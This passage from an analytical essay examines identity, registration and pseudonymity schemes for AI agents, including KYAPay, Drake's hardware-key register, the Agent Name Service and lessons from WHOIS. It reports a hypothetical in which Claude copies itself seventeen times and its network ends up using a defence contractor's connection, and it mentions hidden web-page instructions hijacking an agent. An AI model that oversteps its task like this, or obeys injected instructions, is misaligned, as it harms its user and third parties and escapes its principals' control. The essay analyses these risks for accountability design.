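KYAPay leaves monitoring to services, but its issuer still collects a behaviour record of a kind. Each token is for one service, and Agarwal and Jones's example lasts five minutes. Ana's agent therefore has to go back to the issuer for new tokens as it moves around. Agarwal and Jones require the issuer to record every token, including when it was issued, which service it was for and which checks it relied on. After Ana's week, the issuer would have this:

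| Principal | Time | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday | Clinic |
| Ana | Tuesday | Recruiter |
| Ana | Friday | Landlord |

This is nearly the joined table from the previous section. The issuer wouldn't see what the agent asked for, but if the clinic had registered its fertility unit as a separate service, the entry would reveal that too. Agarwal and Jones reasonably want the records for audits and disputes. But when an agent needs a new token for each place it visits, an issuer's promise to handle only identity is weaker than it sounds, because the issuer still records those visits.

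AG9 has a similar weakness. When a platform checks in real time whether a human owns an agent, the check reveals to VeryAI that the agent is on that platform. Requests to approve payments and posts also reveal the agent's activity at the most sensitive moments. VeryAI could limit what it stores, but the design still lets it observe this activity.

A designer can avoid this with a credential that the agent reuses and that services verify without contacting the issuer. Withdrawal is then slower, because the issuer has fewer chances to tell services that a credential is no longer valid.

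A single company can also perform functions that a specification keeps separate. Vouched's documentation treats identity and permission as separate layers, so a recognised agent has no authority until somebody grants it. Yet Vouched creates the agent's private signing key on its own servers and keeps an encrypted copy. According to cheqd, it also runs KnowThat.ai, a registry with a reputation model. Anyone assessing a KYA scheme should check which firm performs each function, as well as whether the design separates them.

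### Checking the person once or checking every agent

Ana may use one agent for shopping and another for medical appointments. Her passport is the same for both, so a second passport check would create another copy of her data and add very little new information. What she permits does change between agents, and she might let the shopping agent spend €200 and the medical agent spend nothing.

This suggests checking the person once and recording a new permission for each agent. The schemes mostly work this way. In KYA-OS, the permission is a separate credential limited to the task, and in AG9, Ana pairs each agent individually. The national identity layer proposed for China also verifies a person once.

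Zach Meltzer, VeryAI's chief executive, told Biometric Update that one verified person can now stand behind thousands of agents. A limit per person works only if the service can recognise that two agents have the same principal.

KYAPay allows that only in part. At a given service, all of Ana's agents on one platform share a pseudonym, so the service can count them together. If she uses a different platform, the issuer must give her a different pseudonym. A ticket seller with a limit of four tickets per person would see Ana as three people if she used three platforms, and could sell her twelve. The same rule that protects her from being tracked between platforms also weakens the limit. The issuer could enforce the limit itself, since it knows all three pseudonyms, but then it would have to learn about her ticket purchases.

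### Passing on a name or only a yes

An issuer can confirm to the recruiter that a real person sent the agent without revealing who she is. In their guide for services, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sharing a "verified" status or a level of assurance rather than the documents behind it.

By default, a KYAPay token identifies Ana only by a pseudonym that differs from service to service. The issuer may add her name, email address or phone number if the service requires it for the action and Ana has authorised its disclosure. The issuer must keep a record of who authorised what. The token can also leave out the reference number of her identity check, which would be the same at every service and could be used to join their records about her.

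The agent's name weakens this protection because every token includes it, and it must be unique on the agent's platform and is the same at every service. Agarwal and Jones acknowledge that the name can link a person's activity if the agent works only for that person. Ana's personal agent would therefore show the clinic and the landlord the same name, even though the issuer gave them different pseudonyms.

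The other weakness is consent. Agarwal and Jones advise services not to demand names for actions such as browsing a catalogue, but a service can ignore that advice. If every landlord in the city refuses agents that withhold a name, Ana will have no real choice about authorising her agent to share hers. A designer who wants services to accept a "yes" instead of a name has to specify which actions allow them to ask for more, and somebody has to enforce those limits.

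Shops have reasons to want more than a yes-or-no answer. Visa (2025) includes "preserving visibility into the consumer" among the problems its Trusted Agent Protocol should solve for merchants. With the consumer's consent, a merchant can receive email addresses, phone numbers, loyalty numbers and references to stored cards, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025). Some of this information helps with delivery or refunds. A loyalty number lets the shop recognise a customer, which is useful to Ana if she wants her discount but otherwise lets the shop track her.

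### Checking every act or only risky ones

A scheme can require a verified principal before an agent does anything, or wait until it tries something dangerous. Three examples show where waiting makes sense:

- Opening a bank account gives someone a way to receive and move stolen money.
- Renting a large number of AI chips could let someone train or run a powerful system.
- Ordering synthetic DNA could supply part of a dangerous pathogen.

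In each case the possible harm is large, and the seller is well placed to check. The bank, the chip provider and the DNA company all have to set up an account or deliver something, and they can ask for a name then. Records of the agent's earlier visits to a clinic or a flat listing would not help them much. The name can go to the one business that needs it, without becoming part of an ID that the agent shows elsewhere.

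The difference in exposure can be large. Take a country with a million agent users, of whom 20,000 attempt one of these risky acts in a year, and assume that 2% of people lack an acceptable document. These figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them:

| | Check everyone | Check only at risky acts |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for documents | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| People turned away | 20,000 | 400 |
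| People whose documents are on file | 980,000 | 19,600 |

Universal checking turns away fifty times as many people, and a complete breach exposes fifty times as many documents. To justify this, universal checking would have to prevent a lot of additional harm in everyday errands.

Checking who stands behind an agent might prevent some spam, fake reviews and scam calls. These consist of acts that look harmless one at a time, so a rule applied to each act separately will miss them. A service can deal with part of this by limiting how much an unverified agent may do in a day and asking for proof of a real person above that limit. This is a much weaker requirement than asking everyone for an identity document before they can use the service.

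Loosemore proposes that services check three things on every consequential request: who sent the agent, whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action stays within the service's own limits. None of these checks necessarily requires a legal name. He is less sure that methods from payments will suit benefits, health, housing and complaints. His doubt seems right, because a wrong payment can often be refunded, but there is no similar remedy for a missed hospital appointment or a lost flat.

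### The case for strict checks

People who want stricter checks start with how agents affect existing ones. In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) expect payments to move from explicit human instructions towards decisions made through agents. According to Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*, they argue that KYC and multi-step logins were built for a person who approves each transaction. Once an agent starts the payment, a bank has to establish both whose agent it is and what that person wanted.

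Fraud detection has the same difficulty because banks train their models on human behaviour, so the models can't reliably tell an odd agent from a normal one. According to PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent*, the IMF note therefore recommends that regulators require financial bots to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities.

*What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent*, by the identity-checking company Incode, objects that the standards the note endorses verify the agent and its instructions but never the human behind the action. Incode has a commercial interest in this objection, but it is sound as far as it goes. If a thief takes over Ana's account, her agent's credentials will still be valid even though the thief is giving the orders.

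Agarwal and colleagues argue more broadly that agents are tools through which people and organisations do business with each other, and that liability must end with some human party. They add that verification helps honest users, because a service that can tell principals apart can block one abuser without blocking the platform's other customers. In Cloudflare's story about Ezra, this would spare the three innocent clients. A verified agent is also less likely to be blocked by measures aimed at bots.

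These arguments support different checks. The fraud-model argument applies to agents that move money, and linking such an agent to a legal entity could mean linking it to its deployer. Incode argues for a fresh confirmation from Ana at the moment of a serious act, which is different from requiring a name on every request. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the responsible party might be the principal, the developer, the platform operator or someone else. Together, the arguments make a good case for strict checks on payments and other serious acts, but not for requiring a verified name before a landlord tells an agent when the flat is free.

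Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a discussion among lawyers and payment specialists, describes the move from KYC to agent identity as a clash between the internet's privacy norms and the banking system's identification requirements. A personal agent moves between these two settings several times a day, and a scheme that applies the banking requirements to everything it does would eliminate the privacy norms of the internet.

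### What would count as evidence that checks work

The promoters of KYA schemes predict less fraud, but they mostly offer figures about adoption. cheqd (2026), a company that works with Vouched, reports that about 27,000 servers and agents are registered in Vouched's system. Vouched counted nearly 10,000 visitors to the KYA-OS resources in the four months after it gave the specification away. These figures show that developers are interested, but they don't measure whether the schemes reduce fraud.

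A useful test of these checks would compare losses at similar services with and without them. It would also track whether abusers move to services that don't check, since a fall in fraud at one service matters less if they do. And it would count the honest people who gave up or couldn't pass.

The same standard applies to lessons from older rules, including bank KYC, compulsory SIM card registration and South Korea's former real-name rule for online comments. The number of customers identified, cards registered or reports filed measures how much checking was done, but to measure how much crime or abuse it prevented, researchers need an estimate of what would have happened without it. Even a rule that worked in one of these areas might not carry over to agents, because one person can run many agents at once and a stolen credential can be used at machine speed.

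### Straw principals and borrowed identities

A straw principal is a real person who lets someone else's agent operate under their name. Their documents are genuine and they pass every check, so better document scanning doesn't help. When victims trace the agent, they find somebody who was paid a small sum and may have no money to compensate them.

Whether this pays depends on the price. If renting an identity costs *r*, and an abuser can run *n* agents under it that each earn *g* before someone blocks them, the scheme is profitable when

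*n* × *g* > *r*.

If renting an identity costs €50, a spammer whose agents earn 10 cents each needs more than 500 agents to make a profit. With a limit of five agents per person, he earns 50 cents and loses €49.50 overall. A fraudster who can steal €2,000 with one agent still makes €1,950, so the rent and the limit do little to deter him.

So identity checks combined with a limit per person should work well against cheap abuse in bulk but badly against a few valuable crimes, even though strict checks seem most justified for those crimes. To prevent them, a service needs defences that still work when the name is genuine but misleading, such as a delay before large transfers or a cap on a new customer's spending. AG9's repeated palm scans would require a straw principal to be available each time, but he can charge for that.

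An abuser can also steal an identity after an honest person has passed the check. In the guide for services, Agarwal and colleagues warn that people could capture, collect and resell long-lived tokens. They recommend that tokens for serious actions last only a few minutes. Even a fresh token proves only that the principal had authorised the agent when the issuer created the token. If hidden instructions on a web page take over Ana's agent a minute later, the token is still valid and points to Ana. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want services to ask for new confirmation before high-value actions.

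### People who cannot pass, and data that can leak

Every kind of check excludes somebody. A passport check excludes people without a passport. AG9 needs an app and a palm scan. Visa's programme needs an eligible card and, in most cases, a passkey on the user's device. If the passkey setup fails, the agent can't make purchases unless Visa has approved an exception. KYAPay rules out anonymous payment.

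People who rely on an agent because of a disability can't be expected to run the errand in person instead. A scheme can exclude fewer people by accepting several kinds of evidence and asking only for what the act requires. For example, a library doesn't need a government ID to let an agent renew a book, so a person without one should still be able to use an agent for that.

Identity checks also create a target for thieves, because a checking firm may hold passport scans or biometric data for people who use hundreds of different services. If that data is stolen, Ana can replace her passport but not her palm print.

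An issuer's records may be even more dangerous. In KYAPay, services can't match Ana's pairwise pseudonyms with each other, but the issuer's token records contain all of them. Someone who stole those records could use them to link leaked logs from the clinic and the recruiter.

KYAPay allows a partial remedy. A separate firm can check Ana's documents and keep the evidence, while the issuer stores only the result and a reference number. If the issuer never collects her name, a thief would have to break into both firms to connect her passport to a visit to the clinic. This separation doesn't protect her if one company owns both firms, or if the issuer asks for her name to open an account.

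## Running the register: what is taken from the domain name system

Once an issuer has checked Ana, someone has to keep a list of agents that a clinic can consult, in which no two agents share an identifier. Several proposals model this list on the domain name system (DNS), which keeps names such as example.com unique worldwide and directs browsers to the right computer.

### How someone registers a domain name

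Suppose Ana's landlord wants a .com name for a website about his flats.

1. He goes to a registrar, a retailer such as GoDaddy, pays a yearly fee and gives his name, address, email and phone number.
2. The registrar asks the registry operator whether the name is free. For .com the operator is Verisign, which keeps the only master list of .com names.
3. If nobody has the name, Verisign adds it to the list and publishes the technical record that lets browsers find his site.
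4. Anyone can then look the name up in a public directory. For decades this was WHOIS, which showed the landlord's contact details along with the registrar and the dates. Since January 2025 a newer protocol called RDAP has officially taken its place.

ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the system, decides which endings may exist, contracts with the operators and accredits the registrars. The landlord can keep his name if he changes registrar, but he can't move a .com name to a rival of Verisign. He only leases the name, so a stranger can register it if he stops paying.

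### A register built on hardware keys

Drake's draft for a worldwide register of agents copies the domain name system's division of labour. A governance authority sets policy and accredits the other bodies, one registry operator keeps the master list, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue their credentials. Domain names are leased, but in Drake's draft an agent's identifier never expires and never passes to another agent.

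The landlord's registration began with his name and address. An agent's enrolment in Drake's strongest tier begins with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most modern PCs that holds secret keys and doesn't release them:

1. The agent's computer presents the certificate that the manufacturer issued for the TPM's built-in key. The registrar checks it against a list of accepted manufacturers.
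2. The registrar sends a secret that only this TPM can decrypt. The TPM uses it to prove that it has created a second key, for everyday signing, inside the same component.
3. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the built-in key, *f* = SHA-256(*K*), which is a short code that any registrar would compute identically.
4. The registry operator rejects the enrolment if *f* already belongs to another identity. Otherwise it issues an identifier.

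The identifier consists of 20 random consonants, for example id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. Without vowels or digits it can't spell a word or resemble a phone number, so nobody has a reason to hoard attractive ones. There are 19^20, or about 3.76 × 10^25, possible strings, so the directory is also hard to harvest by guessing. If it held ten billion agents and someone tried a million strings a second, the first hit would take about 3.76 × 10^15 guesses, or 119 years. Random strings don't protect against someone who collects identifiers from the logs of clinics and landlords.

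Drake sorts agents into five tiers according to where the signing key is kept:

| Tier | Where the key is kept | Does it limit how many identities someone can create? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A computer's physical or firmware TPM | Yes, one per TPM |
| Portable | A physical security token | Yes, one per token |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A key service run by a cloud company | No, the company can create more keys |
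| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

The top two tiers make Sybil attacks expensive. At a hypothetical price of €30 per token, 10,000 false identities would cost €300,000, while 10,000 software keys cost almost nothing. But Ana's agent runs on her deployer's servers alongside thousands of others, and a server's TPM normally supports one identity. Unless the deployer buys a token for each customer, her agent will be in the virtual or declared tier. The protection that distinguishes Drake's scheme therefore doesn't cover most agents that companies host for consumers.

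A victim also needs a person to sue, because a security chip can't pay damages. In May, Drake allowed the register to hold an optional email address for an agent's human operator. In October, Drake removed contact details from the register and left registrars to collect them if they choose to or the law requires it. A victim who looked up an identifier could then find excellent evidence about the chip but no one to sue. Domain name registrars ask every registrant for a name, though many registrants lie, and that requirement is a large part of what a victim would want an agent register to copy from the DNS.

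The October version concedes that a permanent identifier can indirectly expose information about an agent's operator or user, a risk Drake had neglected in arguing against pseudonyms for agents.

### Where Drake's proposal stands

Drake is the draft's only author. Anyone may submit such a document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has neither adopted nor endorsed this one. In April, Drake intended the draft to become a formal standard, but has since relabelled it "Experimental". Drake replaced version 03, from May, before it was due to expire on 24 November 2026. Version 05 came out on 27 October and expires on 30 April 2027.

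The software is at the beta stage. Drake reported just over 20 test identities in May, and he runs both of the services he lists as accepting them, an email provider and a chat platform. According to Drake, the trial register can check and create entries, but its commands for changing them don't work yet. He has tried the TPM procedure described above on four TPMs, but his registrar still uses an older procedure. The promises about moving between registrars and surviving an operator's failure are therefore untested in use.

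### Using domain names that already exist

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) attaches each agent to a domain name that its operator already controls, instead of building a new worldwide list. An example is ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com, where "v1.0.0" is the software version. A registration authority first makes the operator prove control of the domain, for instance by adding a code to its DNS records. The authority then issues certificates and enters the registration in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed. Any change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration.

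Courtney and colleagues motivate their proposal with the example of a company whose payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has set up a look-alike domain with a valid web certificate, and the agent can't distinguish it from the supplier's domain. Basic registration would not prevent this, because an attacker can supply everything it requires: a domain, a version, a network address and a certificate request. The payer also needs to know the supplier's real domain or insist on its Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for organisations that is optional in the draft.

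GoDaddy employs one of the draft's authors and runs a working registry. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* explains that the company's own certificate authority signs the certificates for agents' servers. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intends to launch the Agent Name Service as an open standard, with supporting statements from Cloudflare, Salesforce and Cisco. The service has far more industry support than Drake's draft. GoDaddy also sells domain names, and would benefit if every business needed one for its agents.

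The public log suits a supplier's invoicing agent. But if Ana's deployer registered her agent separately, anyone could see, without logging in, when it first appeared, every update since, and when it ended. The deployer can avoid this by registering one name for its whole service and identifying customers' agents some other way.

### The contest for .agent

Companies are also competing to run a new domain ending, .agent. ICANN's application round this year, the first since 2012, drew 1,615 applications. The Week's *How internet domain addresses are controlled* reports ten applicants for .agent, including Meta and OpenAI, while BTC-ECHO's *OpenAI gegen Google und Meta* counts 13. Each application costs $227,000, and rivals for the same ending may end up in an auction. Google paid about $25 million for .app in 2015.

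One of the applicants, Agent Community, is on a track that gives priority to organisations representing a community. An independent panel must award it at least 12 of 16 points, according to its *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* (2026). Agent Community wants to link .agent names to accountable legal entities and verified operators, and accepts that a domain name doesn't make an agent safe by itself.

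Whoever wins .agent becomes its registry operator and may sell names or keep them all. If a deployer such as Meta or OpenAI won, its competitors might have to ask it for names. The public can object to applications until 16 March 2027, and according to TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?*, no new endings are expected to go live before the second half of that year. Identity schemes cannot use .agent until it is live, and even then a name would show who is responsible for an agent only if the registry operator checked.

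### Registering the responsible party, as company registers do

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued for registering agents the way companies are registered. A company files its legal name and an address where a court can deliver papers, so that someone with a claim knows whom to sue and where. In many US states, a company from another state can't bring a lawsuit until it registers, which gives it a reason to register. Courts could likewise refuse to enforce contracts that unregistered agents make.

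This model begins with the person or firm responsible for the agent, which Drake's register lacks, and it needs no special chip. But it has a long record of bad data. The UK's company register, for example, accepted directors' names without checking them for most of its history, and made identity checks compulsory for new directors only in November 2025.

Publishing who is behind a register entry is harder to justify for a person than for a company. The owners of a company get limited liability, and public filings are part of what they give in return. Ana gets no such benefit from using an agent to book a clinic appointment. Even for companies, European law limits what a register may publish. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' beneficial owners to the general public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. For Ana's agent,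 a register could confirm that a responsible person is on file without publishing who it is.

### What one entry should stand for

These registers list different things. Suppose that in a year Ana's agent runs 200 errands, starting a new process for each one and two helpers to assist it. Her deployer updates the software ten times and replaces the hardware once. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what the register counts:

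| What the register lists | Entries for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 1 identity, linked to 2 devices | Different software can run behind the same key |
| Running instance | 600 | Most have gone before anyone complains |
| Software version | 11 | An operator can declare one version and run another |
| Principal | 1 | Doesn't show which of her agents acted |

Copying an agent causes problems for the first of these. If someone copies an agent onto a second computer, the copy doesn't get the hardware key, so it can enrol as a new agent with a clean record even though it has the same memory and habits. A software key can be copied along with the agent, and then both agents can sign as one. The opposite problem, a new agent with an old record, arises when the device changes hands. Drake forbids the transfer of identities but acknowledges that whoever holds the device can sign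 with its key. A fraudster could buy a security token with three years of good behaviour attached and use it to run a different agent.

Software is particularly difficult to register because it can be forked into modified versions that develop separately. The Agent Name Service gives a modified agent a new version number, but only if its operator reports the change. In 2023 Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register large AI models with a national government. A regulator could use such a register to find out who built the model inside Ana's agent, but millions of other agents would share the entry.

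If an agent starts ten helpers, each of which starts ten more, and those do the same, one errand involves 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. Recording each of them centrally would slow the errand down and fill the register with agents that existed for a few seconds. Drake leaves such short-lived processes out of his register and reserves identities for an "independently accountable actor". Instead, each agent could sign a temporary credential for its helpers, naming itself as the parent. If each service kept the chain of credentials it received, an investigator could follow the signatures from a duplicate booking back to the agent that Ana authorised.

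Beyer (2026) starts from the human end of that chain, arguing in *Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* that existing systems authenticate software without a durable link to the person who authorised it. This is close to the opposite of Drake's position, in which human operators are optional.

### Thin and thick identity

How finely a register must distinguish agents depends on whom the law is meant to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* describes both "thin" identity, which traces an act to a responsible person, and "thick" identity, which sorts AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

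The paper's example of a network break-in shows why this sorting is hard. A user asks Claude to speed up her home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Several of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change. The Claude agents could count as one, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

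Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in their paper that thin identity is not enough, because punishing people won't always deter bad behaviour by their agents. They argue that agents make many decisions no human reviews and pursue goals that differ somewhat from their users'. They would therefore penalise the agent directly, for example by taking away resources it needs for its goals. This would give a competent agent a reason to behave, but only if the penalty fell on the agent that did the harm.

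Arbel and his co-authors propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. An AI would need the entity's digital certificate to act for it, so each official act could be traced to a human owner. The AIs in charge of its money would have a reason to share control only with AIs that share their goals. Arbel and his co-authors expect this to produce lasting groups with coherent goals. The law would penalise the entity that holds the money, so no one would have to decide whether there were one or eighteen Claudes.

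This depends on AIs responding to financial loss roughly as firms do, which nobody has shown at this scale. The question hardly arises for Ana, because her agent owns nothing and she or its deployer can be held responsible for what it does. Thick identity also requires a unit that persists and accumulates a history, and this makes her errands linkable. A register for personal agents can therefore do without thick identity and leave it to agents that hold money and work for long periods without supervision.

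### What happened to the public directory

Drake credits the division of labour in the DNS with letting it grow to more than 370 million names. His comparison leaves out the history of WHOIS.

WHOIS began in 1982 as a directory for the small community that ran the early network. ICANN's contracts later obliged registrars to publish each registrant's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Spammers harvested these details. In 2007 ICANN's security advisory committee reported an experiment with newly registered domains and concluded that an email address shown in WHOIS was virtually certain to receive spam. Many registrants paid for a proxy service that put its own details in place of theirs, and others gave false ones. When the research organisation NORC checked a sample for ICANN in 2010, it found only about 23% of the records fully accurate.

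ICANN issued emergency rules a week before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The rules let registrars hide most personal details from the public directory, and many hid more than the law required. By January 2021, according to the consultancy Interisle, 86.5% of registrants could not be identified from the directory, up from 24% before the change. That same year, Lu and colleagues found that over 60% of large providers also redacted records from outside Europe.

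The redaction protected ordinary registrants from spam and stalkers. It also took a tool away from investigators, who used to search for a scammer's email address and find every other domain registered with it. Matching records by a shared identifier also links Ana's clinic visit to her flat search, so a public directory that lets people trace scammers this way would let them trace her too.

Drake's current draft avoids the original mistake of WHOIS, which made registrants' contact details public. Its public lookup never shows contact details or hardware fingerprints, and an agent can reduce its public entry to a minimum. But WHOIS also shows the problems that arise when people with a legitimate reason to see hidden details have no good way to request them.

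### Asking for hidden details

ICANN launched its Registration Data Request Service in November 2023. The service forwards a request for hidden details to the domain's registrar, which decides whether to answer it. Registrars choose whether to take part. There are more than 200 million names under generic endings such as .com, but the two-year pilot received a few thousand requests, and registrars approved only a minority of them.

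Some requests were incomplete, and others concerned names registered through a proxy service, where the registrar's record may not contain the real owner's details. The low approval rate is therefore not a reliable measure of obstruction. The low number of requests may mean that few people need the data, or that those who need it have stopped expecting an answer. The operator of an agent register would have to record why each request failed and what the requester did next to know whether its own request process works.

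The EU has since made some of this compulsory. Article 28 of its NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, requires registry operators and registrars to keep accurate registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and phone number. They must have and publish procedures for verifying it. They must also publish the data that isn't personal and reply within 72 hours to lawful, well-supported requests for the rest, though the reply may be a refusal.

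Article 28 covers domain names, but its structure would carry over to agents. The register holds the registrant's name, the public sees only data that doesn't identify anyone, and the register must reply by a deadline to anyone with a legitimate reason for requesting the rest.

### Does checking registrants reduce abuse?

According to The Week, the internet safety campaigner John Carr complains that ICANN's rules call for checks on the real identities of people who buy domain names, but that these checks don't happen. ICANN's standard contract requires registrars to verify an email address or a phone number, which a scammer can easily supply. A few operators have imposed much stricter checks.

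Denmark's registry operator introduced identity checks for .dk names in 2017. Danish registrants confirm who they are with the national electronic ID, and the operator asks foreign registrants for documents if their applications look risky. The operator reported that the share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeits fell from 6.7% to about 0.1% within a few years. Identity checks should deter fake shops, since the seller needs to keep the same domain name online for a while. But the operator was measuring its own policy, police were seizing counterfeiters' domains in the same period, and the figure doesn't show how many shops reopened under another top-level domain.

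China's experience with .cn is evidence on that last point. In December 2009 the Chinese operator began requiring paper applications with a business licence and identity documents, and stopped accepting individuals. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, compared registration records with spam feeds before and after the change. Spammers largely stopped registering new .cn names and moved to other endings, above all Russia's .ru, so the rule had much less effect on the amount of spam people received than on .cn itself.

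The rules also did serious harm. The number of .cn names fell from about 13.5 million at the end of 2009 to about 4.3 million a year later. Some of the lost names belonged to spammers and speculators, and the end of very low prices explains part of the fall, but the rules shut out every private person who wanted a .cn website.

INFERMAL, a study that ICANN funded and published in 2024, compared the conditions under which criminals register phishing domains. Strict registration requirements were associated with 63% less abuse. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and registrars that let software open accounts or register names automatically had 401% more. These are correlations, and a criminal who avoids one strict registrar may use another. The 401% figure matters most here, because a register for agents will have to let software enrol automatically. Drake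 designed his register so that machines could enrol, with no browser forms or puzzles that test for a human.

Together these results suggest that identity checks move abuse away from the place that checks, and reduce the total only if the alternatives cost more or work less well. A clinic that accepts agents only from one strict register may see fewer fake bookings, but if it also accepts agents from a lax register, abusers will enrol with the lax one.

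### How registers fail

A single shared register gives great power to whoever controls it. In May, Drake warned that a captured or unresponsive governance authority would degrade the whole register. As a safeguard, he let any organisation with a domain name run its own. In October, Drake dropped these separate registers because a person could enrol the same chip once in each and collect several identities. This change made the scheme better at stopping such Sybil attacks, but also more exposed to capture.

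He also changed who may start issuing identities in the shared register. In May, nobody could do so until a governance authority existed. Now an interim operator may run the register first, as long as it publishes its software, deposits copies of the data with a third party and promises to hand over the register later. That promise is easier to keep while the register is small. Once millions of services have stored the register's identifiers, the interim operator will have a strong position in any negotiation about who replaces it.

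The DNS came close to this in 2019, when the nonprofit that owned the operator of .org agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for over $1.1 billion. ICANN had recently removed the cap on .org prices, and charities that had printed their .org addresses on their materials couldn't move them to another operator. ICANN blocked the sale in 2020 after months of protest. Holders of .org addresses had an independent body above the operator that could refuse the sale, but an agent register run by its founder would have no such body.

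Lock-in can also come from the deployer. Drake lets an agent change registrar by signing the request with its own key, without the old registrar's consent. But the key for Ana's agent is stored on her deployer's hardware, so she can't make the move without the deployer. Under the Agent Name Service, her agent's name would probably be part of the deployer's domain, and she would lose it if she changed deployers. The right to leave has to belong to the principal, who needs a key or recovery method that the deployer doesn't hold.

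Records also go out of date. When a domain name lapses, a stranger can register it and receive whatever the previous owner's contacts still send. In 2024 the security firm watchTowr paid about $20 for an expired domain that had once hosted the WHOIS server for .mobi. Within days, more than 100,000 systems that still used the old address had contacted it, including some belonging to governments and to companies that issue web certificates.

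Courtney and colleagues address this danger by requiring the registration authority to recheck who controls the domain at each renewal and software update, and to revoke the old registration if the domain has changed hands. Between checks, a new owner might still pass for the old one. Drake's permanent identifiers avoid reuse, but anyone who loses their only enrolled device permanently loses control of the identity, and the register keeps listing an agent that nobody can operate. A register can reduce both risks by never reissuing an identifier and by marking an entry as inactive when its principal stops confirming it.

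## Choosing identifiers that services cannot join up

A register can hold one entry for Ana's agent without the agent showing that entry's identifier to everyone it deals with. The choice of what to show affects who can match the resulting records. Under some options, the clinic and the landlord can match their records by comparing logs. Under others, they would need the issuer's help or couldn't match them at all.

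Claims about privacy often do not clearly distinguish what a verifier can link alone from what it can link with the issuer's help. The IETF's *Web bot auth Glossary* (2025), for example, defines unlinkability as preventing "the verifier" from correlating an agent's interactions, without specifying whether this holds if the issuer helps.

### One identifier everywhere

The most linkable option is an identifier like a7f3 in the earlier example. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, goes further by putting two permanent identifiers on every request, one for the agent and one for its owner. The agent's identifier is a hash of its founding document and never changes. The owner's identifier leads to a record of a legal identity and may be a national identity number where the law allows it. Each signed record that an agent produces also includes a hash of its previous record, so a missing or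 altered record breaks the chain.

These records would be excellent evidence in a dispute, but Hood acknowledges that someone who obtained several could build a profile of the agent's behaviour. He suggests that platforms replace sensitive owner identifiers with pseudonyms, or that owners who want their activities kept apart set up several agents under separate owner identifiers. With separate agents, Ana would need one for her health, another for work and a third for housing, and would have to know in advance which errands to keep apart.

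In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) also give each agent a globally unique identifier. They add a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of measurements of how the agent performs over time, to catch operators who secretly swap in a different model. If these measurements were distinctive enough, services might use them to recognise an agent even after its identifier had changed.

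### A different pseudonym at each service

KYAPay already gives Ana a different pseudonym at each service. One common way to make such pairwise pseudonyms is with a keyed hash:

*p* = HMAC(*k*, *u* ‖ *s*)

Here *u* is the issuer's internal number for Ana, *s* is the service's domain name, ‖ joins the two, and *k* is a secret key. HMAC is a standard function that turns these inputs into a string that looks random to anyone without *k*. Ana's agent might be 9c41 at the clinic, 2be8 at the recruiter and d07a at the landlord. The same inputs always give the same result, so the clinic can recognise the agent next month, but it can't use 9c41 to find the landlord's identifier, d07a.

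The issuer needs the secret key because, if it hashed only Ana's email address and the clinic's name, anyone with a list of leaked addresses could hash each one the same way and look for 9c41. The issuer must also check that whoever requests a pseudonym controls the domain it is for, or the landlord could request Ana's clinic pseudonym. The agent needs a separate signing key for each service, because services could use a shared public key to join their records, just as they could with a7f3.

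A designer must also decide what *u* stands for. If it stands for the person, all of Ana's agents share one pseudonym at a given service, whichever company runs them. This closes the loophole that let her buy twelve tickets through three platforms. If it stands for the agent, the ticket seller can't tell that her agents act for the same person. Adding the month to the formula changes the pseudonym every month, which would suit a landlord who has no reason to recognise last year's enquirers.

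Anyone who holds *k* can compute all three of Ana's pseudonyms. An issuer that holds *k* can trace a complaint about 9c41 to Ana and, if it obtains the three logs, match them. If Ana's software holds *k* instead, the issuer can do neither.

### The proposal by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu

Pairwise pseudonyms are the basis of a design from a workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met to discuss infrastructure for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe how it would work:

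1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a principal and gives it pairwise identifiers.
2. The agent also files a profile. This names the principal and lists the models inside the agent, the tests they have been through, the company that provides it, and what the agent may do and who authorised it. It may add further details such as the agent's purpose.
3. A service decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for particular parts of the profile, which the agent may permit.

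A neutral third party could hold the principal's details in escrow (discussed in a later section). According to Hadfield and colleagues, the design needs no new law or government body and could start from existing standards.

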